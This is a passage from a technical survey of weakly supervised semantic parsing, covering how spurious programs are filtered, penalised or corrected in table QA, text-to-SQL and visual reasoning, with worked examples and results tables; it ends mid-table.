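Here |*Q*| is the number of groups, and *F*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of groups that return the answers *t* on the chosen tables. The correct group is in *F*<sub>*t*</sub> with probability |*F*<sub>*t*</sub>|/|*Q*|, and if it is, log<sub>2</sub> |*F*<sub>*t*</sub>| bits of uncertainty remain.

Table A splits the groups into sets of two and one, so *H* = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3, or about 0.67 bits. Table B also gives 0.67, since "Finland" leaves one group and "China" leaves two. With both tables, each group has its own pair of answers and the uncertainty falls to 0.

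Pasupat and Liang tried all 142,506 ways of picking five tables out of 30 and kept the set with the lowest *H*. The formula treats a group of three unusual programs as being as likely to be correct as a group of three thousand. This is probably too cautious, because correct groups tend to be large.

### How much the new answers removed

To test the method with perfect answers, Pasupat and Liang took the 252 questions for which they had written a correct program and ran each program on the five chosen tables. The resulting answers ruled out 98.3% of the spurious programs. A single group remained for 32.7% of the questions, and at most three groups remained for 51.3%. With five tables picked at random, those shares were 22.6% and 36.5%. At a removal rate of 98.3%, a question that started with 20,000 spurious programs would still have 340.

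Crowd workers were less reliable. Pasupat and Liang tested the workers' answers on the 177 questions where at least two workers had agreed about the original table. The answers eliminated every program for 11.3% of these questions and the correct group for 9%. The 9% presumably excludes the questions that lost every program, in which case the filter lost the correct program for about a fifth of the questions. For the remaining questions, the filter removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

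Some workers made mistakes, some tables contained impossible data, and some questions had a different natural reading on the altered table. If a program must match all five answers, a single wrong answer can cause a correct program to be rejected. If each answer were right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all five would be right only 77% of the time, but at least four would be right 98% of the time.

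Pasupat and Liang therefore also tried keeping programs that disagreed with at most one answer. The share of questions that lost every program fell to 3%, but the filter then removed only 78% of the spurious programs, leaving 22% instead of about 8%. Their experiments measured only the filtering, not how much better a parser would learn from the remaining programs.

### Lowering probabilities instead of eliminating programs

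*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduces APEL, a system that takes the SQL queries the language model Codex proposes for a question and estimates how probable each one is. A person then sees a small database and chooses which of several results answers the question. Because people can choose wrongly, APEL lowers the probability of the queries that disagree with the choice but doesn't eliminate them.

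Suppose queries A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and return different results, and a worker picks B's result. APEL initially assumes that workers know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise guess, so they would pick the right one of two results 85% of the time. The worker's choice therefore raises B's probability to 0.79. If another worker picks A's result, the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4. Pasupat and Liang's strict rule would have eliminated both queries after these two answers.

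APEL also chooses databases by how much they should reduce uncertainty, but it keeps them small enough for a person to read. It generates large random databases, picks an informative one, then deletes records while trying to keep it informative. For example, one question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names that appear on both lists. A database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat exposes the error, because the wrong query returns "Alice" although neither student has both pets.

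Eleven university students with no SQL experience used APEL on 240 questions from Spider. The databases had about eight records on average. The students chose the right result only 72% of the time, but APEL's final top-ranked query was correct for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex alone. The experts who wrote Spider's original queries were also right 75% of the time, judged by a standard that two of the researchers created using APEL. The correct query was among the candidates for only 88% of the questions, so even perfect answers could not have raised the score above 88%. Zhong, Snell and colleagues did not test whether training on the selected queries improves a parser.

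### Letting the programs vote

In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Kang-il Lee, Segwang Kim and Kyomin Jung test programs without collecting new human answers. They run a question's consistent programs on worlds from other training examples and use the most common result on each world in place of the right answer. They expect correct programs to agree with one another and spurious ones to go wrong in different ways.

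For NLVR, the dataset of true-or-false statements about images, they find the 20 training sentences with the most similar wording and borrow their images, usually 80 in all. Each program *z* receives a score:

*s*(*z*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> 1[*z*'s result on world *j* is the most common one]

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of worlds. A program that agrees with the majority on 60 of 80 images scores 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the filter removes it.

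Tables need more preparation, since a program about `Wins` can't run on a table without that column. Lee, Kim and Jung replace each column and value with a random one of the same type from the new table. If `Wins` becomes `Silver` in one program, it becomes `Silver` in all the programs for that question. They do this for 40 tables. Results on tables vary more than true-or-false results, and few programs may produce even the most common one, so here they score each program by how many programs share its result.

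The filter's gains were small. On the test questions of WikiTableQuestions, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 44.8%, about 17 of 4,344 questions, and the filtered parser had also trained for five extra rounds. On NLVR, Lee, Kim and Jung started with an existing parser whose search they had widened. The wider search had already raised the share of test sentences with four correct labels from 69.9% to 74.0%. The table shows what the filter added, depending on how much each program's vote counted:

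| Votes | Development sentences | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| Equal votes | 78.8% | 74.1% |
| Weighted by the parser's probability | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Weighted by match with the sentence's words | 78.8% | 75.2% |

Almost all of the gain on the test sentences came from giving more weight to programs that matched the wording. That information comes from a word list, not from running programs on other data.

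### When the majority is wrong

Lee, Kim and Jung also labelled the programs for 30 NLVR training sentences by hand. Of the programs the filter removed, 99.5% were spurious, but it removed only 40% of the spurious programs. A threshold of 1.0 would have removed 82%, but the parser did worse when trained with that threshold. They suspect that a strict threshold removes too many correct programs early in training. The 30 sentences came from the last round of search, when the parser was at its best and a majority of its programs was most likely to be right.

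One of their failures shows how the majority can be wrong. For "There are 2 black blocks", a program that checks for *at least* two black objects scored 1.0, while the program for *exactly* two, which they consider correct, scored 0.62. (NLVR's own labels sometimes require the "at least" reading.) A program that only checks whether a box contains any object also scored 1.0, though it always returns true because every box in NLVR contains an object. The two programs that scored 1.0 matched the majority on every borrowed image, so every image must have had at least two black objects. Choosing images by similar wording had left out images with fewer than two, which would have distinguished these programs.

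Varied data isn't enough either, because each program gets a vote, even if several have the same meaning. Suppose a search finds six ways of writing a program that uses rank and four ways of writing the correct one, which uses gold medals. Replacing the columns at random will probably make their results differ, but the six programs then outvote the four, and the filter removes the correct ones.

Spurious programs are most likely to agree with one another when the candidates come from a parser that already favors one kind of spurious program. The parser in Guu and colleagues' experiments that referred to people only by position would fill its beam with programs of that kind. In another scene, a man's position would have nothing to do with his hat, but programs that all pick the person in position 2 would still agree. Accuracy dropped when votes were weighted by the parser's probability, which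 fits this explanation, and Lee, Kim and Jung suspect that the weighting reinforced spurious programs during training. A vote also can't help when the formal language has no correct program for the question, or when the search has found only one or two candidates.

### Test suites for a known query

If an expert has already written the correct query, running it on any new database gives the right answer for free. The difficulty is choosing databases that will expose mistakes. Zhong and colleagues do this without knowing which mistakes a parser will make. Their *distilled test suites*, which they used to measure how often Spider accepts wrong queries, are built from small deliberate errors:

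1. Make one change at a time to the correct query. Replace a number, a string, a column or a comparison, or delete a part. This gives 94 *neighbour queries* on average.
2. Generate a random database with the right columns, types and links between tables. Include some values from the correct query and others close to them.
3. Keep the database if it separates the correct query from a neighbour that no database kept so far can separate. Otherwise, discard it.
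4. Repeat with further random databases, up to 1,000.

If the query asks for people aged 34 or over, its neighbours include "over 34" and "33 or over". The first returns a different result from the correct query only if the data includes someone aged exactly 34, and the second only if it includes someone aged 33. Random numbers would almost never include these ages, so the generator takes values from the query.

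Spider's original databases failed to separate about 5% of the neighbours from the correct query. The random databases reduced this to under 1%, and most of the remaining neighbours meant the same as the correct query. Some had a different meaning, though. For example, a query for dogs younger than average and one for dogs no older than average return different results only if a dog has exactly the average age.

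The suites test every part of the correct query, but a parser's query may contain parts that the correct one lacks. Someone could write a query that differs from the correct one only in extreme cases and still passes. Zhong and colleagues never saw a parser produce such a query, but they recommend checking again as researchers begin to optimise for the new measure.

### Building a database for each pair of queries

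Newer methods also use the parser's query, and build a database on which its result differs from that of the expert's query. *SpotIt*, a tool by Klopfenstein and colleagues, does this by turning the two queries into logical constraints and passing them to a solver. If one query selects numbers above 1 and the other selects numbers above 2, the solver can return a table with the single number 2. SpotIt tries tables of up to five rows, then runs both queries on the data to confirm the difference. It also reuses each database it finds to test other systems' queries for the same question.

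On BIRD's 1,533 development questions, the system with the highest official accuracy fell from 71.32% to 57.82%, and from first place to fourth. It fell because SpotIt found data on which 207 of its accepted queries gave different results from the expert's. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 such cases and found the system's query at fault in only 26%. In most of the others, the expert's query was at fault. If that sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 queries were wrong, which is 3.5% of all the questions. On 36 questions, SpotIt found such differences for all ten systems' accepted queries. The expert's query had a problem in 31 of these cases, and the systems were wrong in only two.

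*Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) returns to random data but draws it from very few values. For numbers, its tool SQLWitness uses 0, 1, a missing value, and the numbers in the two queries with their immediate neighbours. It starts with tiny tables and enlarges them until new data stop exercising new conditions in the queries. SQLWitness took 0.12 seconds per pair on average, compared with 2.28 for SpotIt, and separated more pairs than any other tool in the comparison. It can't separate sorting by longitude from sorting by the absolute value of longitude, because it never generates negative numbers. An and Rigger suggest running SQLWitness first and giving a solver the pairs that SQLWitness fails to separate.

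*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses a language model to write a new database from the question and the list of tables and columns, without showing it the expert's query. When a parser's query had to match the expert's on both the original database and the new one, the accuracy of ten systems fell by roughly 3 to 14 percentage points. The expert's query returned nothing on about 18% of the databases written for BIRD. Such databases make weak tests because very different queries can both return an empty result, as *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out. In principle, a learner without annotated programs could use databases written this way, but someone would still have to answer the questions on them.

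### Using the test during training

The strongest evidence about training comes from Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*. They trained Kimi-K2.6, a large language model, with a reward of 1 for any query that returned the same result as the expert's query. They then used VeriEQL, the solver-based tool that SpotIt extends, to check the rewarded queries over 300 training steps. For an average of 32.8% of these queries, VeriEQL found a database on which the model's query and the expert's returned different results. The rate stayed between 28.8% and 38.4% and did not fall as the model improved.

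In one case, the expert's query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. Both returned the same number because each of that customer's orders contained one item.

The 32.8% is an estimate of how many rewards went to wrong queries. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL sometimes reports a difference between two queries that disappears when a real database system runs them, which would make the estimate too high. VeriEQL also can't handle some kinds of query, and the estimate would be too low if any of those queries were wrong.

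For this reason, Zhu and colleagues reduced the reward for a refuted query from 1 to 0.8 rather than to 0. This may not be enough to discourage such queries on hard questions. In GRPO and similar methods, training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct, four are refuted and eight return the wrong result. The average reward is 0.45, so training still reinforces the refuted queries. If 12 attempts are correct and four are refuted, the average is 0.95 and training discourages the refuted ones.

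The new reward raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two corrected versions of a set of BIRD questions. Only part of this gain came from the database check, because the reward also penalised failing to work through the background notes supplied with a question. Correcting the training data made a larger difference. Training with the ordinary reward on about 2,500 examples that experts had checked raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points over the original model, and the new reward's gains were in addition to these. A stricter test penalises correct answers when the expert's query is wrong, and training with the new reward on nearly four times as many uncorrected examples lowered the original model's accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points.

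## Using the wording of questions to reject spurious programs

The wording of a question is evidence already present in the training data, whereas testing a program on altered data requires a right answer for every new table or image. For example, "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" contains no word about times, so a program that looks for the longest time is suspicious even without a test on a second table. Misra and colleagues' policy shaping used clues of this kind to guide the search. Wording can also connect questions to one another, because a phrase should usually mean the same thing from one question to the next.

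Much of this research uses NLVR, the dataset of true-or-false statements about images.

### Replacing words with types

The statements "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" have the same structure. In *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Omer Goldman and colleagues replace the words that differ with types, so both statements become "There are QUANTITY NUMBER COLOUR SHAPE touching the wall". They do the same to the programs, where `IsYellow` and `IsBlue` both become a test for COLOUR. They need only seven types and a list of 25 word-to-symbol pairs. About 200 abstract sentences cover roughly half of the training set.

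The method has four parts:

1. Goldman and colleagues wrote abstract programs by hand for 106 abstract sentences.
2. They filled in the types with random colours, numbers and so on, which produced 6,158 sentences with programs, and trained a parser on these pairs.
3. They trained the parser further on NLVR's own sentences and labels, rewarding a program only if it gave the right label for all four images.
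4. During this training, they stored the abstract form of each program the parser found, along with its average reward over all sentences with the same abstraction. For each new sentence, the search takes the ten best abstract programs, fills in that sentence's colours and numbers, and adds them to the beam. It also adds their unfinished beginnings at every step, which can rescue a correct program that the beam would have dropped.

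Suppose twelve sentences share the abstraction, and a spurious program that ignores the wall matches all four labels for one sentence in four. The program is tested on 48 images instead of four, and its average reward will be about 0.25, while the correct program's will be close to 1. But the average is used only to choose which programs enter the beam. The spurious program still receives the full reward for any sentence where it matches all four labels.

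These are the results on development sentences. Each version includes a second network that re-ranks the finished programs.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| Stored programs added only when finished | 82.3% | 62.2% |
| No stored programs | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| Generated sentences only, no training on labels | 77.7% | 52.4% |
| Stored programs but no generated sentences | 71.4% | 41.2% |
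| No stored programs, and only real sentences that match the 106 patterns | 58.2% | 17.6% |

Without the stored programs, training on labels barely changed the accuracy already reached by training on the generated sentences. The labels helped much more when programs found for one sentence could be reused for others with the same abstraction. The full method reached 82.5% accuracy on the hidden test set, compared with 67.8% for the best earlier system.

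The method needs the 106 annotated programs as well as labels. It also needs a narrow domain like NLVR's, which has three colours and three shapes that people describe in predictable words. Goldman and colleagues recommend the approach for similarly narrow uses, such as calendars and restaurant bookings. It wouldn't suit WikiTableQuestions, where nobody could list all the words people might use.

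About half of the parser's errors involved objects with several descriptions, or descriptions inside other descriptions. In some of these, the parser left out a condition. For example, its program for "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items" included the three blue items but not the yellow circle.

### Counting the words a program leaves out

Dasigi, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Search for Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, penalise such omissions directly. They wrote a list of fewer than 40 rules that map words to program symbols, and gave each program a cost:

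*C* = λ*S* + (1 − λ)*T*

*S* is the *coverage cost*, the number of symbols that the sentence triggers but the program lacks. *T* is 0 if the program returns the right answer (for NLVR, on every image), and otherwise equals the highest coverage cost possible for that sentence. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

One of Dasigi and colleagues' examples is "There is exactly one square touching the bottom of a box". It triggers four symbols: `count_equals`, `1`, `square` and `touch_bottom`. With λ = 0.5, programs that all return the right labels would have these costs:

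| What the program checks | Missing symbols | *S* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one square touches the bottom | None | 0 | 0 |
| There is exactly one square | `touch_bottom` | 1 | 0.5 |
| There is exactly one yellow square | `touch_bottom` | 1 | 0.5 |
| There is an object | All four | 4 | 2 |

A program that contained all four symbols but returned a wrong label would also have a cost of 2, so this setting penalizes ignoring the whole sentence as much as getting the answer wrong.

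As the third row shows, *S* does not penalize a program for adding a condition on yellow that the sentence doesn't mention, because *S* counts only what is missing. *S* also ignores how a program arranges its symbols. For example, "a yellow object above a black one" and "a black object above a yellow one" trigger the same set of symbols.

Training alternates between two stages, and the programs get longer as it goes on:

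1. An exhaustive search finds short programs that return the right answer. The learner keeps the 10 or 20 with the lowest coverage cost for each question, and trains on them with maximum marginal likelihood (MML).
2. Starting from this parser, the learner runs beam search on *all* the training questions and adjusts the weights to lower the average cost of the programs in the beam. These programs can be longer than those in the first stage.
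3. The improved parser searches for a new set of programs that return the right answer, and the cycle begins again. It stops when accuracy on development questions no longer rises.

On NLVR, a parser trained from scratch learned nothing without the coverage cost, and the cost still helped when training started from the short programs. Without any annotated programs, the full method reached 82.9% on the hidden test set, slightly above Goldman and colleagues' 82.5%.

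The gain was smaller on WikiTableQuestions, where the answers already rule out more wrong programs. On one split of the data, MML on a fixed set of programs scored 42.2%, repeated rounds of MML scored 43.1%, and the full method scored 43.8%.

The same word can also signal different operations. A rule that links "most" to a maximum helps with "the most points" but penalises the correct program for "at most two points". The penalty doesn't rule a program out, so one that breaks a bad rule can still score best if the alternatives return wrong answers. Dasigi and colleagues also built the list of rules into the parser, which adds a learned bonus to the scores of triggered symbols that are not yet in the program. Training can reduce this bonus, unlike the fixed bonus that hurt Misra and colleagues' parser.

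### Reading the same phrase alike

Nitish Gupta, Sameer Singh and Matt Gardner took Dasigi's parser and added a reward for treating a shared phrase in the same way. Their paper, *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, uses this pair of sentences:

- "There is a yellow object above a black object."
- "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object."

As the parser writes each symbol, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the sentence, with more weight on the words it draws on most. If at least 0.6 of that weight falls on the shared phrase, the method assigns the symbol to the phrase. The correct program for the first sentence should have `yellow`, `above` and `black` assigned to the phrase, while a spurious program that checks only for a black object has just `black`.

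The method then compares these symbols with the ones that the second sentence's programs use for the phrase. The correct programs for the second sentence are unknown too, so the method uses every program in the beam that returns the right labels, weighting each by the probability the parser assigns it. The comparison uses the F1 score, which is 1 when the two sets of symbols are identical and lower when either set contains symbols the other lacks.

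Suppose the beam for the second sentence holds two such programs. One uses all three symbols for the phrase and the other uses only `black`. Comparing the full set with `black` alone gives an F1 score of 0.5. The consistency rewards for the first sentence then depend on which program the parser prefers for the second:

| Program for the first sentence | Second sentence: 70% full set, 30% `black` | Second sentence: 20% full set, 80% `black` |
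|---|---|---|
| Correct: `yellow`, `above`, `black` | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Spurious: `black` | 0.65 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the reward favours the correct program. In the second, the parser has already learned to ignore most of the phrase, and the reward reinforces this mistake. Agreement between sentences is evidence of a correct reading only if the parser is more often right than wrong about the phrase. The labels offer some protection, since a program that checks only for black objects will fail on many images, but a slightly wrong program that rarely fails could spread from one sentence to another.

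The reward also depends on the correct programs for two such sentences sharing their parts, but in Dasigi's programming language they often did not, because it had special functions for common combinations. The program for "There are items of at least two different colors" used a function that counts the colors among objects, while the program for "There is a box with items of at least two different colors" used another that did the counting inside each box. The special functions made programs shorter and easier to find, but a parser that had learned "items of at least two different colors" in one sentence had to learn it again in the other. Gupta, Singh and Gardner replaced the special functions with a general box filter that takes any test on objects, so the phrase translates the same way in both sentences.

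The table gives development results, averaged over ten runs for the two new versions:

| Parser | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Dasigi and colleagues | 85.4% | 64.8% |
| With the new language | 88.2% | 73.6% |
| With the new language and the consistency reward | 89.6% | 75.9% |

On the hidden test set, the two changes together raised accuracy from 82.9% to 89.5% and consistency from 64.3% to 74.0%. Most of the improvement on development sentences came from the language. The smaller effect of the reward is partly a matter of reach. Gupta, Singh and Gardner listed 11 sets of equivalent phrases by hand, such as "COLOUR block at the base" and "the base is COLOUR", and could find partners for only 1,420 of the 3,163 training sentences. A new domain would need a new list. (The parser to which Lee, Kim and Jung later added their voting filter uses both the new language and the reward.)

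### Giving each part of a program its own words

A parser can also learn which words correspond to which parts of a program without a word list. Experts marked these alignments by hand in SQUALL. In *Learning Semantic Parsers from Denotations with Latent Structured Alignments and Abstract Programs*, Wang, Titov and Lapata (2019) have the parser infer them, but restrict which alignments are allowed.

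One question asks how many silver medals the nation of Turkey won, and the answer is 0. The correct program selects the row for Turkey and returns its value in the `Silver` column. A spurious program finds the row with the most silver medals, moves up one row and returns the number of silver medals there, which is also 0. The spurious program uses the `Silver` column twice, once to choose a row and once to choose a value, but the question contains the word "silver" only once.

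The parser first generates an outline with empty slots, such as "select a value from ROW and COLUMN". It then fills each slot using a stretch of the question, and the stretches for different slots may not overlap. In the correct program, "nation of Turkey" fills the row slot and "silver" fills the column slot. In the spurious program, both slots match the word "silver", but only one can use it, so the other must be filled using words that give little support for that column.

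There are too many possible alignments to try each one. Instead, the parser calculates how likely each slot is to go with each stretch of the question across all the alignments that obey the rule, then fills the slot from a weighted average of the stretches. The rule therefore makes the spurious program less probable but not impossible.

Wang and colleagues compared this parser with one that chooses words for each slot independently, and with one that writes the whole program in a single stage:

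| Parser | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 38.3% | 74.7% |
| Two stages, independent slots | 41.4% | 75.3% |
| Two stages, no overlap | 44.5% | 79.3% |

The last row is 4.5 points above Agarwal and colleagues' learned reward on WikiSQL, but only 0.4 points above it on WikiTableQuestions. WikiSQL's annotated queries also make it possible to check directly whether the parser favors correct programs over spurious ones. Among the programs that returned the right answer to a question, the parser with the no-overlap rule gave the correct ones an average log-probability of −0.37 (a probability of about 69%), compared with −0.85 (about 43%) with independent slots.

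The rule fails for questions where one word corresponds to two parts of the correct program. A correct program for "Which nations won more silver medals than Turkey?" has to look up Turkey's silver medal count and then compare the other nations' counts with it. It uses the `Silver` column twice, as the spurious program did.

### Recovering the question from the program

If a program expresses the whole meaning of a question, the program alone should be enough to roughly reconstruct the question. *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (Cheng and Lapata, 2018) trains a second network, an *inverse parser*, to do this. Training then rewards the parser for programs from which the inverse parser can reproduce the question with high probability. For a question about the baseball teams that Dave Eiland coached, the original parser selected a program based on his batting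 statistics. With the inverse parser added, it selected one that uses Freebase's records of coaching jobs.

The inverse parser has no annotated programs to learn from either, so it has to learn from whatever the parser proposes. Cheng and Lapata therefore introduced it gradually. They first trained the parser on answers alone, then trained the inverse parser alongside it for one pass through the data without letting it influence the parser, and only then let it do so. In some versions they also trained one or both networks beforehand on a lexicon, which pairs phrases such as "is influenced by" with Freebase relations. These are the average F1 scores on two sets of Freebase questions:

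| System | GraphQuestions | Spades |
|---|---|---|
| Without the inverse parser | 17.30 | 32.4 |
| With the inverse parser | 17.33 | 33.1 |
| With a lexicon for the inverse parser | 17.67 | 35.5 |
| With a lexicon for both networks | 18.22 | 37.6 |

The inverse parser added little until it had a lexicon. One reason is that it can recover a question from a wrong program. If a parser always translated "gold medals" as `Rank` and "rank" as `Gold`, an inverse parser could learn the swap and still reproduce every question. Reconstruction rewards a parser for giving different meanings different symbols, but the right symbol for each meaning has to come from the answers or from prior knowledge such as the lexicon.

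Shao and colleagues keep the answers in charge. They list the programs that return the right answer before training begins, and then repeat two steps:

1. Pick one of a question's listed programs at random, in proportion to the parser's probabilities, and train a *question reconstructor* to write the question from it.
2. Find the listed program from which the reconstructor is most likely to write the question, and train the parser on that program.

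They derive this from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(question and answer; program) = *H*(question and answer) − *H*(question and answer | program)

*H* is uncertainty given the table or text. Training can't change the first term, so it has to reduce the second by choosing programs that make the question easier to predict.

Hard EM also trains on one program per question, but picks the one that is most probable *given the question*. That can favour a short program that drops a condition. One of Shao and colleagues' questions asks for the kickoff time of a game against the St. Louis Cardinals that CBS showed. A spurious query checks only the opponent. Nothing in that query would lead the reconstructor to generate "CBS", so the query that checks both conditions should score higher. An unwanted condition should also lower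 a program's score, because it would raise the probability of words that the question lacks, whereas the coverage cost does not penalise unwanted conditions.

On WikiSQL, the method scored 85.6%, compared with 84.1% for hard EM and 86.2% for the same parser trained on annotated queries. On DROP, whose questions require arithmetic on a text, its F1 score was 72.9, compared with 72.4 for the cautious version of hard EM, which trains only on confident choices.

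The gap was wider when Shao and colleagues checked the solutions. They examined 50 DROP questions that all three methods had answered correctly but with different solutions. The model trained with the reconstructor had a correct solution for 58% of them, the cautious version of hard EM for 30% and ordinary hard EM for 10%.

A harder test used the 10,000 WikiSQL training questions with the most candidate queries, about 1,555 each on average. With hard EM, the parser produced the exact annotated query for fewer than 14% of questions. The results with a reconstructor depended on what the reconstructor had learned beforehand:

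| Question reconstructor | Exact query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, no earlier training | 24.9% | 67.5% |
| Same network, first trained to repair damaged questions | 48.5% | 68.4% |
| BART, a language model trained on general text | 45.6% | 68.4% |

Pretraining roughly doubled the share of exactly correct queries but raised the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Repairing damaged questions trains a network to reuse words from its input, which may make it more likely to produce queries whose column names appear in the question. It would then be less likely to learn arbitrary codes like the one that swaps rank and gold.

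Shao and colleagues also tried Cheng and Lapata's objective on DROP, starting from a model already trained with hard EM. The F1 score fell to 36.3 within 1,000 steps. They attribute the difference between the two methods to how each uses the reconstructor. Cheng and Lapata's objective uses the reconstructor's probabilities as a reward, which can be unstable, and it may reward programs that give wrong answers. Shao and colleagues' method uses the reconstructor only to choose among programs that give the right answer.

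### Annotating a few programs

Several of these methods need someone to write word lists or sets of phrases, but that person could instead write programs for a few well-chosen questions. In *Merging Weak and Active Supervision for Semantic Parsing*, Ni, Yin and Neubig (2019) train a parser with MAPO, the method that stores successful programs, until the parser stops improving. They then select some training questions, obtain annotated programs for them, replace the stored programs with these, and resume training.

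WikiSQL already has annotated queries, so Ni and colleagues could simulate the annotator:

| Annotated questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 76.3% |
| 1,000 (1.8%) | 78.6% |
| 10,000 (17.7%) | 79.8% |
| All 56,355 | 80.3% |

Choosing more carefully which 1,000 questions to annotate raised the result from 78.6% to 79.0%. Ni and colleagues describe the 79.0% as a gain of 6.4 points over the earlier MAPO result of 72.6%, but 3.0 of those points came from extending the programming language to cover more of WikiSQL's queries, and the annotations added the other 3.4.

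The choice of questions mattered a great deal. A thousand random questions gave only 76.4%. The 78.6% came from questions for which the parser had found no program with the right answer, and the 79.0% came from the subset of these on which it was least confident. The parser's confidence alone was a poor guide, because by the end of ordinary training it assigned a probability above 0.9 to its program for 84% of the training questions it got wrong.

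Choosing questions to annotate in this way mostly helps when the search has failed to find a program that gives the right answer. The parser treats a question with a stored spurious program as solved, so it never selects that question for annotation. Annotations on other questions can still help indirectly, by teaching the parser what a shared phrase means.

On WikiTableQuestions, annotated programs helped much less when the parser already had handwritten rules. Without the trigger-word rules that restrict MAPO's initial search, the parser answered 8.5% of test questions correctly. Fifty annotated programs raised this to 34.1%, and a hundred to 37.7%. With the rules, it answered 42.7% correctly without any annotated programs. Adding fifty made no difference, and adding a hundred raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

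An annotator can also save effort by writing only a *sketch*, which lists a program's operations and leaves out the columns and values. For "Which country is the #1 gold medal winner?", the sketch contains a maximum followed by a lookup. Accuracy on WikiSQL was 77.2% with 1,000 sketches and 78.6% with 1,000 full programs. A sketch excludes programs that reach the right country by other operations, but it can't exclude one that takes the maximum of the wrong column, such as silver medals when the same country leads in both.

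## Unfaithful intermediate steps in modular neural networks

The parsers described so far run programs built from operations that people wrote. If a program contains `argmax`, the interpreter picks the maximum. This doesn't work when the program has to run on a photograph, because no one can write an exact rule for finding dogs in one. A *neural module network* therefore replaces the handwritten operations with small neural networks, called *modules*, which learn from examples.

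*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for questions about images. For "What color is the bird?", the program is `describe[color](find[bird])`. The `find` module gives each part of the image a probability of showing a bird, and `describe` predicts a colour from the selected part. The same modules serve many questions, so `find` can also locate dogs or cars.

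A modular neural network can reach a right answer for a wrong reason in two ways. Its program can be spurious, as in any semantic parser, or the program can be correct while a module computes something other than what its name suggests. A system is *faithful* if each step computes what it is supposed to.

Suppose a photograph shows two black dogs and a white one, and the program for "How many black dogs are there?" is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. The table compares the intended modules with a pair that training might produce. A 1 means the module selects that dog.

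| | Intended `find` | Intended `filter` | Learned `find` | Learned `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count | | 2 | | 2 |

The learned `find[dogs]` selects only the black dogs, so `filter` removes nothing. The intended version also outputs 2, so training on the label does not favor it. This is a reasoning shortcut of the kind described earlier. The mistake matters for the sentence "All the dogs are black", whose program compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. If `find` still selects only the black dogs, both counts are 2 and the network wrongly outputs "true".

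Even then, the final answer may not reveal the problem. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) shows a network judging whether that same sentence is true of an image with two dogs, one of which is not black. Its `find[dogs]` module missed one of the dogs, but the network still gave the right answer, "false".

### How much the networks depended on program labels

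The first module networks took their programs, or *layouts*, from fixed rules applied to a grammatical analysis of the question. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, let the network choose among several layouts, and trained it without any labelled ones:

1. A ready-made parser analyses the grammar of the question. Each ordinary noun or verb becomes a `find`, each name becomes a `lookup`, and each prepositional phrase becomes a `relate` applied to a `find`.
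2. The system combines these fragments in different ways to produce a short list of layouts.
3. A network scores the layouts and samples one. REINFORCE then adjusts the scores according to how probable the resulting answer made the right one, while ordinary gradient descent trains the modules.

On VQA, a dataset of questions about more than 200,000 images, this raised accuracy from 58.7% with fixed layouts to 59.4%. On a small set of geography questions, it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 54.3%. The grammatical parser largely made up for the lack of program labels, since it left only a few simple layouts to choose from. For VQA, Andreas and colleagues also let the question influence the answer directly, because it helps to know, for example, that most bears are brown. This makes a right answer weaker evidence that the modules worked.

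The parser failed on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with long questions. One question is about the size of a cylinder to the left of a metal object, which is to the left of a sphere. Each question comes with the program that generated it. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) converted these programs into expert layouts and trained a network to copy them. They then dropped the expert and used policy gradient to search for better layouts.

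Without the expert, the network reached 69.0%, barely more than the 68.5% of an earlier network without modules. On questions that compare two objects' size, colour, material or shape, it scored between 49% and 54%, about the same as guessing yes or no. With the expert and the later search, it scored between 83% and 93% on these questions. But search without an expert reached 96.2% on SHAPES, a much simpler dataset with only 244 different questions.

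Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, studied how many labelled programs CLEVR requires. They explain that learning from answers alone is difficult because the program generator has to choose operations before the operations have any meaning, while the modules have to produce correct answers from programs that may not match the question. They therefore first trained the generator on a small set of labelled programs, then trained the modules on the programs it generated for all the questions, and finally trained both together with REINFORCE.

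| System | Program labels | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
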